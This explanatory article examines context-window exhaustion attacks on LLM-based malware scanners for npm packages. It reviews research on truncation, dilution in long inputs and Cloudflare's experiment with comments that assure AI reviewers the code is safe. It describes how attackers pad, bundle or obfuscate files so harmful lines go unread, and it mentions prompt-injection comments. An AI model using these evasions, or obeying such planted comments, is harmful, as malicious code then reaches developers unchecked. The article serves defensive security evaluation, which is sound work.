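# Context-window exhaustion as an attack on LLM security scanners

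## How does a language-model scanner read code, and how can too much text hide part of it?

Context-window exhaustion is a way to get malicious code past a security scanner that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions about text and code. An LLM can take only a limited amount of text in one request, and its answers become less reliable as the text gets longer. An attacker who makes a file or package long enough may keep the harmful lines from reaching the model, surround them with so much irrelevant code that the model misses them, or make the scan too slow or expensive to finish.

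An LLM scanner sends code to a large language model to check whether the code is malicious or vulnerable. Security teams run these scanners on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), whole repositories and packages (ready-made components that programmers download from public registries). npm, the main registry for JavaScript, has more than 3.57 million packages, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When a developer types `npm install`, npm automatically runs any installation scripts that the package declares, with the developer's full privileges. A verdict that arrives after installation may come too late, even if the developer has not yet used any of the package's code. Socket, a company that sells package scanning, ran its LLM scanner on an average of 17 million package versions a quarter, according to *Leveraging Large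 Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024).

### From package to verdict

A small npm package might contain a dozen JavaScript files and a manifest called package.json, which gives the package's name, version, dependencies and installation scripts. The scanner unpacks the package and lists the files to analyse. Some scanners send every file to the model, while others first run a rule-based tool that needs less computation and send only the files it flags. The scanner joins the text of a file to a fixed set of instructions and sends both to the model as one request. A program called a tokenizer converts the request into tokens, the units in which a model reads text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The model replies in text, usually in a fixed format that lets the scanner extract a score and compare it with a threshold.

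SocketAI, the scanner that Zahan and colleagues describe, follows these steps closely. For each file, it subtracts the tokens its own instructions use from the model's limit and leaves the rest for the code. The instructions define malware, give examples such as data theft and hidden backdoors, and tell the model to trace paths from where the code reads data to its sinks, the operations that can do harm, such as running a command or sending data over a network. The reply includes a malware score between 0 and 1. In their tests, a package counted as malicious if any of its files scored above 0.5. Under that rule, a package with harmful code in only one file would pass as clean if the scanner never read that file and scored the others correctly.

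The simplest scanners make a single call to the model per file. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, tested one whose prompt asks for just two numbers: how malicious the code is, and how confident the model is in that rating. (CASHEWS itself is a tool that shortens JavaScript files before an LLM scanner reads them. All four of its authors give Socket as an affiliation.)

A multi-stage scanner calls the model several times about the same file. SocketAI first collects three reports on the file from GPT-4, or five from GPT-3.5. It then has the model criticise those reports against the code, and finally asks for one consolidated report. Every stage sends the code again, and the later stages also include the reports from the stage before, so a file that only just fits into the first request can be too long for the next one.

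An agent, by contrast, chooses which files to open. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents LLMVD.js, an agent built to find vulnerabilities rather than malware. It lists directories, searches for risky patterns and opens the files that look relevant. A recursion limit of 54 keeps it from looping forever. *CHASE* (Toda, 2026) describes an agent system for PyPI, the Python registry, in which a planning stage assigns parts of the analysis to specialised worker agents that also use conventional security tools. It takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package. Because an agent does not have to load a whole package, total size affects it less than it affects the other designs, but it can still miss harmful code in a file it never opens.

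### Tokens and the context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including the instructions and the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also call the range from 200,000 to 1 million tokens common.

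Context windows used to be much smaller. SocketAI's tests ran on models with limits of 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, and many earlier models were limited to 512. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 and judged that inputs too long for the model affected, or probably affected, a third of them. It also found that about 49% of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens and 29% exceed 1,024. Current models can easily fit a single function of that length, so the problem now is with large files and whole packages.

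A file's size in characters is a poor guide to its size in tokens. Tokenizers use few tokens for character sequences that were common in their training text and break rare sequences into small pieces. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, the phrase "Hello World" has 11 characters and takes 2 tokens (5.5 characters per token), while the name "_0x50e6" has 7 characters and takes 6 tokens (about 1.2 characters per token). At 5.5 characters per token, a file of 600,000 characters comes to roughly 110,000 tokens and fits in a 200,000-token window. At 1.2, it comes to 500,000 tokens and does not fit. Most real files fall between these ratios (Noirot Ferrand and colleagues equate a megabyte with about 250,000 tokens, or four characters per token), but a scanner that sets its limit in bytes will still accept some files that overflow the window and refuse others that would fit.

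Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to read, and it tends to turn ordinary text into the rare sequences that take many tokens. Common techniques replace meaningful names with strings of letters and digits, encode pieces of text, and rebuild parts of the program only when it runs. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran a one-line program that prints "Hello World!" through an off-the-shelf obfuscation tool, and it grew from 6 tokens to 790, about 132 times as many. Some of that growth probably comes from code that the tool adds once per file, so a long program may grow by a much smaller factor.

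### Why large files are often innocent

Bundling is the common practice of merging a program and its libraries into one or a few large files. Developers do it with tools such as webpack, Rollup and esbuild to simplify distribution and make web pages load faster. A bundle can run to several megabytes, and the package's own logic may be a small fraction of it. Because the libraries already make the file long, an attacker who slips a few lines into an existing bundle doesn't need to add padding, which is text or code that lengthens a file without affecting what it does.

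Noirot Ferrand and colleagues assembled 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious and half benign. Of the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, 346 were benign (about 14% of all the benign files) and 166 were malicious (about 7% of the malicious ones). Benign packages greatly outnumber malicious ones on npm, so the benign share of long files there must be higher than the two-thirds in this balanced sample. A scanner that blocked every long file would therefore mostly block legitimate software.

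Obfuscation does not prove malice either, since some publishers use it to protect their intellectual property. The package @kittycad/lib, which has over 5,000 downloads a week, is harmless, but a model flagged it because it contains a long encoded string with bundled code inside. To help prevent this kind of error, SocketAI's instructions include a rule against reporting minified code (code with its spaces removed and its names shortened to reduce its size) as obfuscated.

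Most packages fit into a current window. Ni and colleagues counted the tokens in the JavaScript files of 17,151 packages released or updated in December 2025, and nine out of ten had no more than about 147,000. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, found that more than one in six packages across the whole registry exceed 128,000 tokens. The samples and the limits differ, so the two results need not conflict. If even one in ten npm packages did not fit, that would be more than 350,000 packages.

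### What happens to a file that does not fit

A scanner can truncate an oversized input, cutting it to a fixed length so that the rest never reaches the model. It can also split the input into pieces and scan them separately, which is called chunking, or it can skip the file.

The scanner's developers do not always make this choice deliberately, because the model provider's interface has its own default. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists two settings. By default, a request that exceeds the window fails with an error. Under the setting "auto", the interface drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. On newer Claude models, Anthropic accepts a request even if the input and the maximum length of the answer together exceed the window. If the answer then hits the limit, the model stops generating and the reply includes a code giving the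 reason. A scanner that ignores this code may be left with a report that breaks off before the score.

A scanner may also skip files because a package has too many of them, even if each one is short. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, and their version stopped at 20 files per package, so it never read harmful code deep in a directory tree. It caught only 44% of the malicious packages in their test. They also blame cautious scoring and the stage in which the model has to challenge its own findings, so the low detection rate can't be attributed to the file cap alone.

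For example, suppose the model has a window of 200,000 tokens and the scanner reserves 10,000 of them for its instructions and the answer, leaving 190,000 for code. The file has 400,000 tokens, and the harmful lines are at token 300,000.

| What the scanner does | Code that reaches the model | The harmful lines |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the start | Tokens 1 to 190,000 | Unread |
| Keeps the start and the end in equal parts | Tokens 1 to 95,000 and 305,001 to 400,000 | Unread, by a margin of about 5,000 tokens |
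| Splits the file into three equal pieces | All 400,000 tokens, in three requests of about 133,000 each | Reach the model in the third piece |
| Skips the file | None | Unread |

Either way of truncating discards 210,000 tokens, more than half the file. Splitting takes at least three requests, because two halves of 200,000 tokens would each exceed the 190,000 available. The harmful lines are then about 33,000 tokens into the third piece. The model may still overlook them, or may need a definition from another piece to understand them. With a window of 1 million tokens, the scanner could send the whole file at once, but the model would have to find the harmful lines among 400,000 tokens. An attacker could also exceed the larger window by writing a longer file.

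### Unread code, dilution and unfinished scans

Long inputs can make a scanner fail in different ways that need different remedies, but reports on these attacks often treat them all as the same failure.

The model cannot analyse code that truncation or skipping keeps from it, so a more capable model with the same window does not help. Every scan misses the same lines as long as the file and the cutting rule stay the same. An operator can detect the gap by comparing the number of tokens in the package with the number the scanner sent to the model.

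Dilution occurs when a model receives relevant code but fails to notice it because of the irrelevant text around it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot". Wyss and colleagues likewise treat weaker performance on long inputs as a separate problem from the hard limit of the window. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) also distinguishes truncation, which can remove code that the verdict depends on, from the noise that harmless code adds even inside a long window. A larger window lets the scanner send code that previously went unread, but the additional irrelevant text can make dilution worse. Dilution is also harder to spot from the scanner's logs, because the scanner sent every token and received a well-formed verdict with no sign of an error. An operator can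 detect it only by testing the scanner on long files that are known to be malicious.

A scan doesn't finish when the scanner runs out of time, money or permitted steps, or when the provider rejects the request. Slow designs have little time to spare. The version of SocketAI that Guo and colleagues built took 146 seconds per package on average. An unfinished scan gives no verdict, so the outcome depends on whether the scanner fails open, letting the code through, or fails closed, holding it back. A timeout or an error message usually leaves a record. There may be no record when the scanner skips a file containing harmful code, if it finishes the remaining files and reports on the package as though it had read everything.

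These techniques differ from prompt injection, which is text placed in the scanned material that the model may take for instructions, such as a comment telling it to rate the file as safe. Both can occur in the same campaign. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes prompt injection as a recent addition to Shai-Hulud, a series of attacks that spread through npm packages. Prompt injection requires the model to read the text and act on its meaning. Padding that pushes harmful lines past a cut can be meaningless, and the model need not respond to it. In dilution, the model reads the surrounding text, but that text contains no instructions. An unfinished scan results from the amount of work, whatever the text says. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in scanned code therefore does not protect against excessive length, and a length limit will not stop a one-line injection.

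### What the attacker controls

In their threat model, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the source code of an npm package, either by publishing a new package or by taking over a developer's account, credentials or automated build system and altering an existing one. This attacker may obfuscate the code, bundle it, generate parts of it at run time, or add large blocks of data and prompt-like text. For updates, Wyss and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker has gained control of an originally benign package and can change any of its contents. The attacker therefore decides how many files there are, how long they are, and where the harmful lines go.

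For the attack to work, a JavaScript engine must be able to parse the file and execute the harmful lines, either during installation or later when a program calls the package. This rules out some disguises but does little to limit the file's length, because the engine has no context window. It can run a 400,000-token file in full even if the scanner has read less than half of it.

The attacker does not control the scanner. The defender picks the model, writes the instructions, and sets the truncation rule, the time limit and the treatment of files that the scanner could not read. But these settings may not be secret. Zahan and colleagues printed SocketAI's prompts and scoring rules in their paper, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues discuss attackers who know how their tool works. A defender would be unwise to assume that an attacker cannot guess where a fixed truncation rule cuts the text.

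### Coverage and error rates

Coverage is the share of files, or of code, that a scanner analyses. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passes as benign, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. With long inputs, the false-negative rate depends heavily on how the evaluator treats files that the scanner could not read.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues count those files as benign, reasoning that nobody could check so many by hand at the scale of npm. Their false-negative rate therefore combines malicious files that the model never received with those it received and misjudged. Suppose a test set has 100 malicious files, and the scanner can read 70 of them and flags 63. Coverage is 70%, and the false-negative rate is 37% by this method but 10% among the files that the scanner read. A better model with the same context window could catch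 at most 7 of the 37 missed files. To catch the other 30, the defender has to find a way to get the code to the model.

Other studies exclude long inputs. Zahan and colleagues excluded exceptionally large packages to stay within a $3,000 budget, and favoured packages below the 75th percentile of size (at most 25 files or 175 KB). Wyss and colleagues criticise this choice and note that many other LLM-based security studies ignored samples that exceeded the window. Such an evaluation would give 10% for the invented scanner above, which would be correct for short files. Studies that report coverage should also state the unit. In the 400,000-token example, a scanner that keeps only the start of the file has 100% coverage if it counts files, but 47.5% if it counts tokens.

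## Can a model miss malicious code that fits in its context window?

A model can miss malicious code even when every line of it fits in the window. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, showed the model DeepSeek-V3 the same malware at three lengths. The shortest version held only the malicious logic, which they had cut out by hand. A longer one held every file with a sensitive call, such as a command to run another program, and the longest held the whole repository. They used 50 malicious projects in each of five languages and counted inputs that overflowed the window separately, so the model had received all the code in the misses below. (The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.)

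| Language | Missed, malicious logic only | Missed, files with sensitive calls | Missed, whole repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1 of 50 | 7 of 48 | 7 of 43 |
| Python | 0 of 50 | 0 of 34 | 0 of 30 |
| Go | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 43 |
| Java | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 44 |
| PHP | 0 of 50 | 1 of 44 | 1 of 27 |

In JavaScript, the model missed about one repository in six. Zhao and colleagues blame irrelevant or excessive code, but that does not explain why the model missed almost nothing in the other languages. The test also has no benign samples, so it can't measure how often the model would raise false alarms. And anyone who cuts out the malicious logic by hand has already found it, which is part of a scanner's job.

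### Why more text can weaken a model

A language model uses attention to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token it processes, the model computes a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the result. If one relevant token has a score of *s* and each of *n* irrelevant tokens has a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n*). With *s* = 10, that is about 85% among 4,000 irrelevant tokens but only 5% among 400,000. The relevant token would need a score about 4.6 points higher to keep its 85%. Real models compute many sets of weights at once, over many layers, so a relevant token's weight falls less regularly than in this example.

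Irrelevant text does more damage when it resembles the target, because it also gets a high score and competes with the target. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by keeping the right passage in the input and varying the passages around it. Passages that a search system had picked as similar to the question lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as the number of passages rose. Ordinary software contains many near-matches for malware, because harmless programs also read files, run commands and send data. *Representation Matters* (2026) describes a vulnerability-detection case in which the prompt fit within the context limit, but the model focused on a buffer-size calculation in an unrelated routine and missed the relevant memory allocation.

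Position may matter too. A model learns from its training texts how to use information about the order of tokens. If few of those texts are very long, the model has little training in connecting passages that are tens of thousands of tokens apart.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and put filler between the question and the information needed to answer it. They also checked whether the models could still find the original problem by asking for a word-for-word copy. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could find the information but used it less well. It copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

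The filler in that test was a set of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell on every task for both of the small open models they tested, Llama and Mistral-7B. They then blocked attention to the filler. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% with no filler to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. Blocked tokens get no attention weight, so attention could not have spread over the filler. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the numbers and the question.

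Distance does not explain everything either. When Du and colleagues moved the blank space to the front, so that the information was right next to the question, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In this test, however, the models could attend to the blank space again. Each test removed only one of the two possible causes, so distance and attention to the blank space may both contribute.

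Du and colleagues suspect, in line with earlier work, that the models learned a bias about position during training, but they did not test this by retraining a model on longer texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) offers some indirect support. It adjusts how a model encodes position to suit the question, which raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 28.5% to 46.1% on a hard search test. The adjusted model's score still fell as the text grew, from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000.

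### From planted sentences to harder tests

In early tests of long inputs, researchers hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked the model a question about it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between, a pattern they called "lost in the middle." The finding is historically important, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

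A planted sentence is unusually easy to find. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that it stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. The question may also repeat words from the sentence, so a model can succeed by matching them. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes most of that overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

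The difference shows up in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* also tested. On NoLiMa, its accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task from the RULER benchmark, it fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. A good score on one long-text benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, though the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from word matching because the tasks also differ in other ways.

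Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found similar trouble in larger models. The 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input grew, "even on simple tasks".

Researchers disagree about whether models fail to find the relevant text in a long prompt or fail to reason about it once they have found it. Du and colleagues found that performance fell even when the model had located the right text, whereas *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. That study uses NoLiMa-style texts of up to 1 million characters and requires models to cite the hidden sentences that support their answers, which helps distinguish a failed search from a failed inference. If a scanner's model can find the suspicious lines but judges them badly in a long prompt, a second request containing only those lines may help. When Du and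 colleagues tried this on arithmetic problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. This remedy won't work if the model never finds the lines, because the second request can't include them.

### Why malicious code is harder to find than a sentence

A prompt for detecting malicious packages can't specify which words the model should look for. The harmful code might steal a password, open a backdoor or download another program, and the same operations appear in legitimate software. For example, a request to a remote server is normal in an update checker but suspicious in a library that formats dates. The model has to infer the program's purpose before it can judge whether an operation belongs there.

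The evidence may also be spread across several places. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. One function could report success while returning an empty pointer, a reference to no object, which might be a deliberate signal to the rest of the program. A function in another file then used the pointer without checking it, which created the vulnerability. Neither function alone establishes the flaw, so a model that reads both still has to connect them. Malware can be split in the same way, with code that collects data in one file and code that sends it in another.

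A benchmark question also always contains something to find, while most packages a scanner reads are harmless. A model with a lower threshold for flagging long inputs would catch more malware but also flag more legitimate bundles.

### What happens when the same flaw moves through a file

Comparing detection rates in short and long files is a poor way to measure dilution, because long files may also contain harder problems. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), models reviewing code had F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed problems and false alarms) of at least 0.657 on small changes and 0.070 or less on changes of more than 50 lines. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.847 on artificial changes and 0.066 on real ones. If the real changes were also longer, most of the apparent effect of length could come from the difference between artificial and real code. *RepoDebug* (2025)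 found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at debugging code of 500 to 1,000 tokens than shorter code, but it did not test the same bug in files of different lengths.

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, did hold the flaw fixed. They chose 15 real vulnerabilities, five each of three common types:

- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser
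- SQL injection, which lets an attacker alter a database command
- path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder

Each flaw sat in a block of roughly 500 characters, which was moved in 500-character steps through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. Code from the same file or repository filled the rest. This produced 530 combinations of file and position for each type of flaw. Six models from 2023 and 2024 read each combination five times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two versions of Mixtral. A model succeeded only if it quoted a line that the real fix had changed.

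The models located a flaw less often when it came later in the file or when the file was longer, and position had the stronger effect. In the two longer file sizes, their wrong answers were mostly in the first 6,000 characters. Sovrano and colleagues call this pattern "lost in the end". The longest files, at 25,000 characters, were only about 5% of what GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accept. For SQL injection, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 began to struggle once the file exceeded 4,000 characters.

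Sovrano and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to look near the top of a file instead of analysing all of it. In the 794 real vulnerable files they collected, flaws often occur within the first 10,000 characters, and models could have learned this habit if their training data has the same pattern. They did not test this explanation. The experiment is also limited as evidence about malware because it covers only 15 flaws, all of them programming mistakes, and moving code around may have introduced syntax errors. Still, the same flaw appeared at every position, so harder flaws lying deeper in the files can't explain the decline. Cutting the real files into smaller pieces also raised the share of flaws the models found, though it caused more false alarms.

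*SoK* (2025) found that a vulnerability's position within a single function had no significant effect on detection, and that models detected vulnerabilities in longer functions more often. These results need not contradict the file experiment. A typical function in the files that Sovrano and colleagues collected has only about 1,000 characters, so even a flaw at the end of the function is close to the beginning. A longer function may also contain more of the code that a model needs to recognise the flaw.

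*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a newer study, found a weak spot in the middle instead. It tested how surrounding code affects models that write software, which is a different task from detecting flaws. The models received existing code that included a safeguard, such as a function that checks user input. Putting the safeguard in the middle of that code lowered security by 0.6 percentage points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points at 64,000. The weak position depends on the model and the task, so a scanner's designer can't assume that one end of a file is always safe. A test with all the malicious lines at the top of the file would miss a weak spot elsewhere.

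### Does irrelevant code always do harm?

The same study provides some of the best evidence that the content of added code can matter much more than its length. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the study's measure of insecure output by at most 0.9 percentage points. Inserting an insecure example raised it by 4.8 points, compared with 0.6 for irrelevant code of the same length in the same place.

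Relevant code can help or hurt detection, depending on the model. Lira and colleagues gave four inexpensive models vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, first alone and then with the functions they call. GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0% on the same 237 functions. Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed, from 99.2% to 97.9%. Adding the code that calls the vulnerable function had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 Mini but reduced GPT-5 Mini's detection rate from 87.8% to 77.0%. The extra code roughly doubled the input, so these losses occurred far below any window limit. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%, and Haiku's steady result may partly reflect a tendency to give that answer.

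*ChainVul* (2026) selected the additional code more carefully, by following the chain of code that leads to a vulnerability's root cause. For flaws that need such context, this improved F1 scores by 7.5% to 13.0% over showing only the code around the repair. Cutting the input to a minimum is therefore a risky way to counter dilution, because it may remove the lines that explain the flaw.

Even at a similar file length, a model can miss a larger share of flaws when there are more of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to insert flaws into files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens and asked other models to list the types present. With one flaw per file, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% in C, 93% in JavaScript, 82% in C++ and 51% in Python. With nine flaws per file, it found only 46% of those in C. The study did not vary length, so it does not show how quickly detection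 falls as files grow. It does show that models can often find a single flaw in a fairly long file, but that one correct finding does not mean the model has examined the rest. This is less serious for a malware scanner, which can block a package after one finding, than for a vulnerability scanner whose users expect a full list.

### Will larger windows and stronger models end the problem?

The best evidence that newer models might miss less comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The software developer Simon Willison reports its results on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, which hides eight very similar requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. A high score therefore requires a model to handle near-matches as well as length. Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and 1 million. Earlier in the year,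 according to the blog CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% at 1 million tokens on the same kind of test.

Stronger models have also held up better in controlled tests. Du and colleagues found that adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 percentage points on arithmetic word problems and 3 on programming. The small open models lost much more on many tasks, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the arithmetic. Models are getting better at security tasks too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks. Results from 2023 or 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model will miss something.

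But strong models still lose accuracy when a long input requires several steps of reasoning. In the GraphWalks benchmark, the prompt lists the connections in a large network, and the model has to follow them. Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's published results, gives these F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
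| Follow connections over several steps, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Follow connections over several steps, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| Find direct connections to one point, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |

At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 found direct connections almost perfectly but made many more errors when it had to follow a chain of them. Tracing a stolen password from the line that reads it to the line that sends it is closer to following a chain. This is only an analogy, since a program contains clues that a bare list of connections lacks.

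Newer models are not always better with long inputs. According to CodingFleet, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-needle test at 1 million tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. A team that upgrades its scanner's model could make dilution worse and not notice unless it repeats its tests on long files. Many scanners will also run on smaller models than the top scorers, because reading millions of packages with a top model is expensive.

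None of these long-context benchmarks measures malware detection or uses filler written by an attacker, who can change the surrounding code after each failed attempt and try again. A scanner's operator can test whether a stronger model has solved the problem by placing the same malicious code at several positions in inputs of several lengths, and running matching benign files for comparison. If the detection rate stays level as inputs get longer but false alarms rise, the model is flagging long files more readily without getting better at distinguishing malicious code from benign code.

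## How far does detection fall as files get larger?

In an experiment that Cloudflare (2026) published in April, language models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 KB but fewer than one in five of those over 3 MB. Cloudflare hosts small programs, called Workers, for its customers. Some customers use Workers for phishing or other abuse, and one had filled a script with comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. The company's threat researchers tested whether such comments work and found that file size affected detection far more.

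Cloudflare tested seven unnamed models, three flagship and four faster and cheaper, on 100 Workers scripts that its blocking rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxies and tunnels (which relay traffic), 7 for file hosting and 6 for streaming abuse. Each model judged 23 variants of each script as malicious or benign. The variants had up to 1,000 added comments in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian, inserted at random between code statements. An earlier round had used snippets of about 2,000 tokens, which were too short to show any effect of file size.

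The study used 18,400 calls, but testing 23 variants of each of 100 scripts once on seven models would take only 16,100. The total matches eight calls per variant of each script. The count of 789 valid answers about the original scripts is also consistent with eight calls each, since seven would give at most 700. Cloudflare does not explain the difference, so the averages below may include an eighth model or count one model twice.

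| Script size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

With no comments added, these rates imply about 33 misses per 100 scripts. In the order of the table, the sum is:

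(36 × 0.059) + (18 × 0) + (3 × 0.292) + (10 × 0.300) + (33 × 0.824) ≈ 2.1 + 0 + 0.9 + 3.0 + 27.2 = 33.2

Scripts over 3 MB make up a third of the sample but account for about 27 of the 33 misses. Detection rates in the table look more like two plateaus than a steady decline. The range between the plateaus is poorly measured because only 13 scripts fall between 500 KB and 3 MB, so a few unusual ones could change the result there considerably.

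### Why did the models miss the largest scripts?

Cloudflare suggests that large libraries may have either pushed the malicious code out of the context window or diluted it inside the window. The results for scripts over 3 MB can't show which explanation is right, because Cloudflare had to cut every script in that group to fit every model. The models' windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of code. The model with the largest window could read at most 93% of a 3 MB script and 44% of the longest script, which was 6.3 MB. The model with the smallest window could read about 13% and 6%. Cloudflare does not report how often the malicious lines remained after the cut.

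Cloudflare says that models with 2.8 MB windows failed to find malicious logic, such as code that sends data out through Telegram, among thousands of lines of harmless framework code. But it gives no detection rate for long scripts that a model received whole. Each model's results on the 13 scripts between 500 KB and 3 MB could have provided a rough rate, because the smallest window was too short for all of them and the largest could hold many of them. Cloudflare published only the average across all models for those size groups.

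Truncation alone can't easily explain why the model with the smallest window had the best detection rate on the original scripts, at 90%, while the others ranged from 59% to 72%. To miss only about 10 scripts in 100, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest, although it received no more than about an eighth of each. Perhaps the fragments contained enough evidence, and the models with larger windows missed it among the extra code. Or this model may have been more likely to label any script malicious. Cloudflare tested no benign scripts, so its data give no false-positive rate that could show which explanation is right.

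The scripts also differed in more than size. A cleaner experiment would put the same malicious code into bundles of different lengths, much as Sovrano and colleagues moved the same vulnerabilities through files of different lengths. Cloudflare used scripts as it found them and does not say which kinds of abuse the large ones contained. If most of them were proxies, for instance, and the models tend to regard proxies as legitimate, detection would be low in that group at any length. Large scripts built on the same library may also resemble one another, in which case the 33 scripts provide less evidence than 33 unrelated scripts would.

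### Were the comments persuasive, or were the files just large?

Cloudflare also sorted the results for the English comments by the share of the file that the comments made up:

| Comments as a share of the file | Valid answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (original script) | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

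The published table has no row for 10–25%. Cloudflare calls the range under 1% the "bypass zone", where a few reassuring comments nudge the model towards a benign verdict. Cloudflare thinks that above 25%, the large number of safety claims becomes a sign of fraud.

But the share also depends on the script's original length. If each comment has 100 characters, 20 comments would make up about 4% of a 50 KB script and 0.04% of a 5 MB script. Adding 1,000 comments would bring the share to about two-thirds in the smaller script, but only about 2% in the larger one. The under-1% row therefore contains a disproportionate number of large scripts, which the models mostly missed even without comments.

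A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole dip, even if the comments did not change any of the models' answers. The table has 4,072 valid answers for scripts with added comments. If 33% of them, about 1,344, were for scripts over 3 MB, and all of those were in the under-1% row, they would make up 53% of that row. Without comments, the models detected 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB and 91.0% of the rest. Combining the two groups in those proportions gives a detection rate of 52%, slightly below the 53.3% that Cloudflare reports. The real mix may differ, since Cloudflare has not published the individual answers.

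The high rates at the other end have a similar explanation. Comments can make up more than a quarter of a file only if the file is fairly small or the comments are very long. Without added comments, the models already detected 96% of scripts under 500 KB, so the rates of 97.9% and 98.9% are only slightly better than normal for small scripts.

The size table is a fairer test because it compares scripts of similar length with and without comments. Adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points in the smallest group and lowered it by about 5 in the largest. Detection fell by 7.2 points for scripts between 500 KB and 1 MB, but that group has only three scripts, and the percentages are consistent with a change from 17 detections in 24 answers to 14 in 22. Weighted by the number of scripts in each group, overall detection was 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20.

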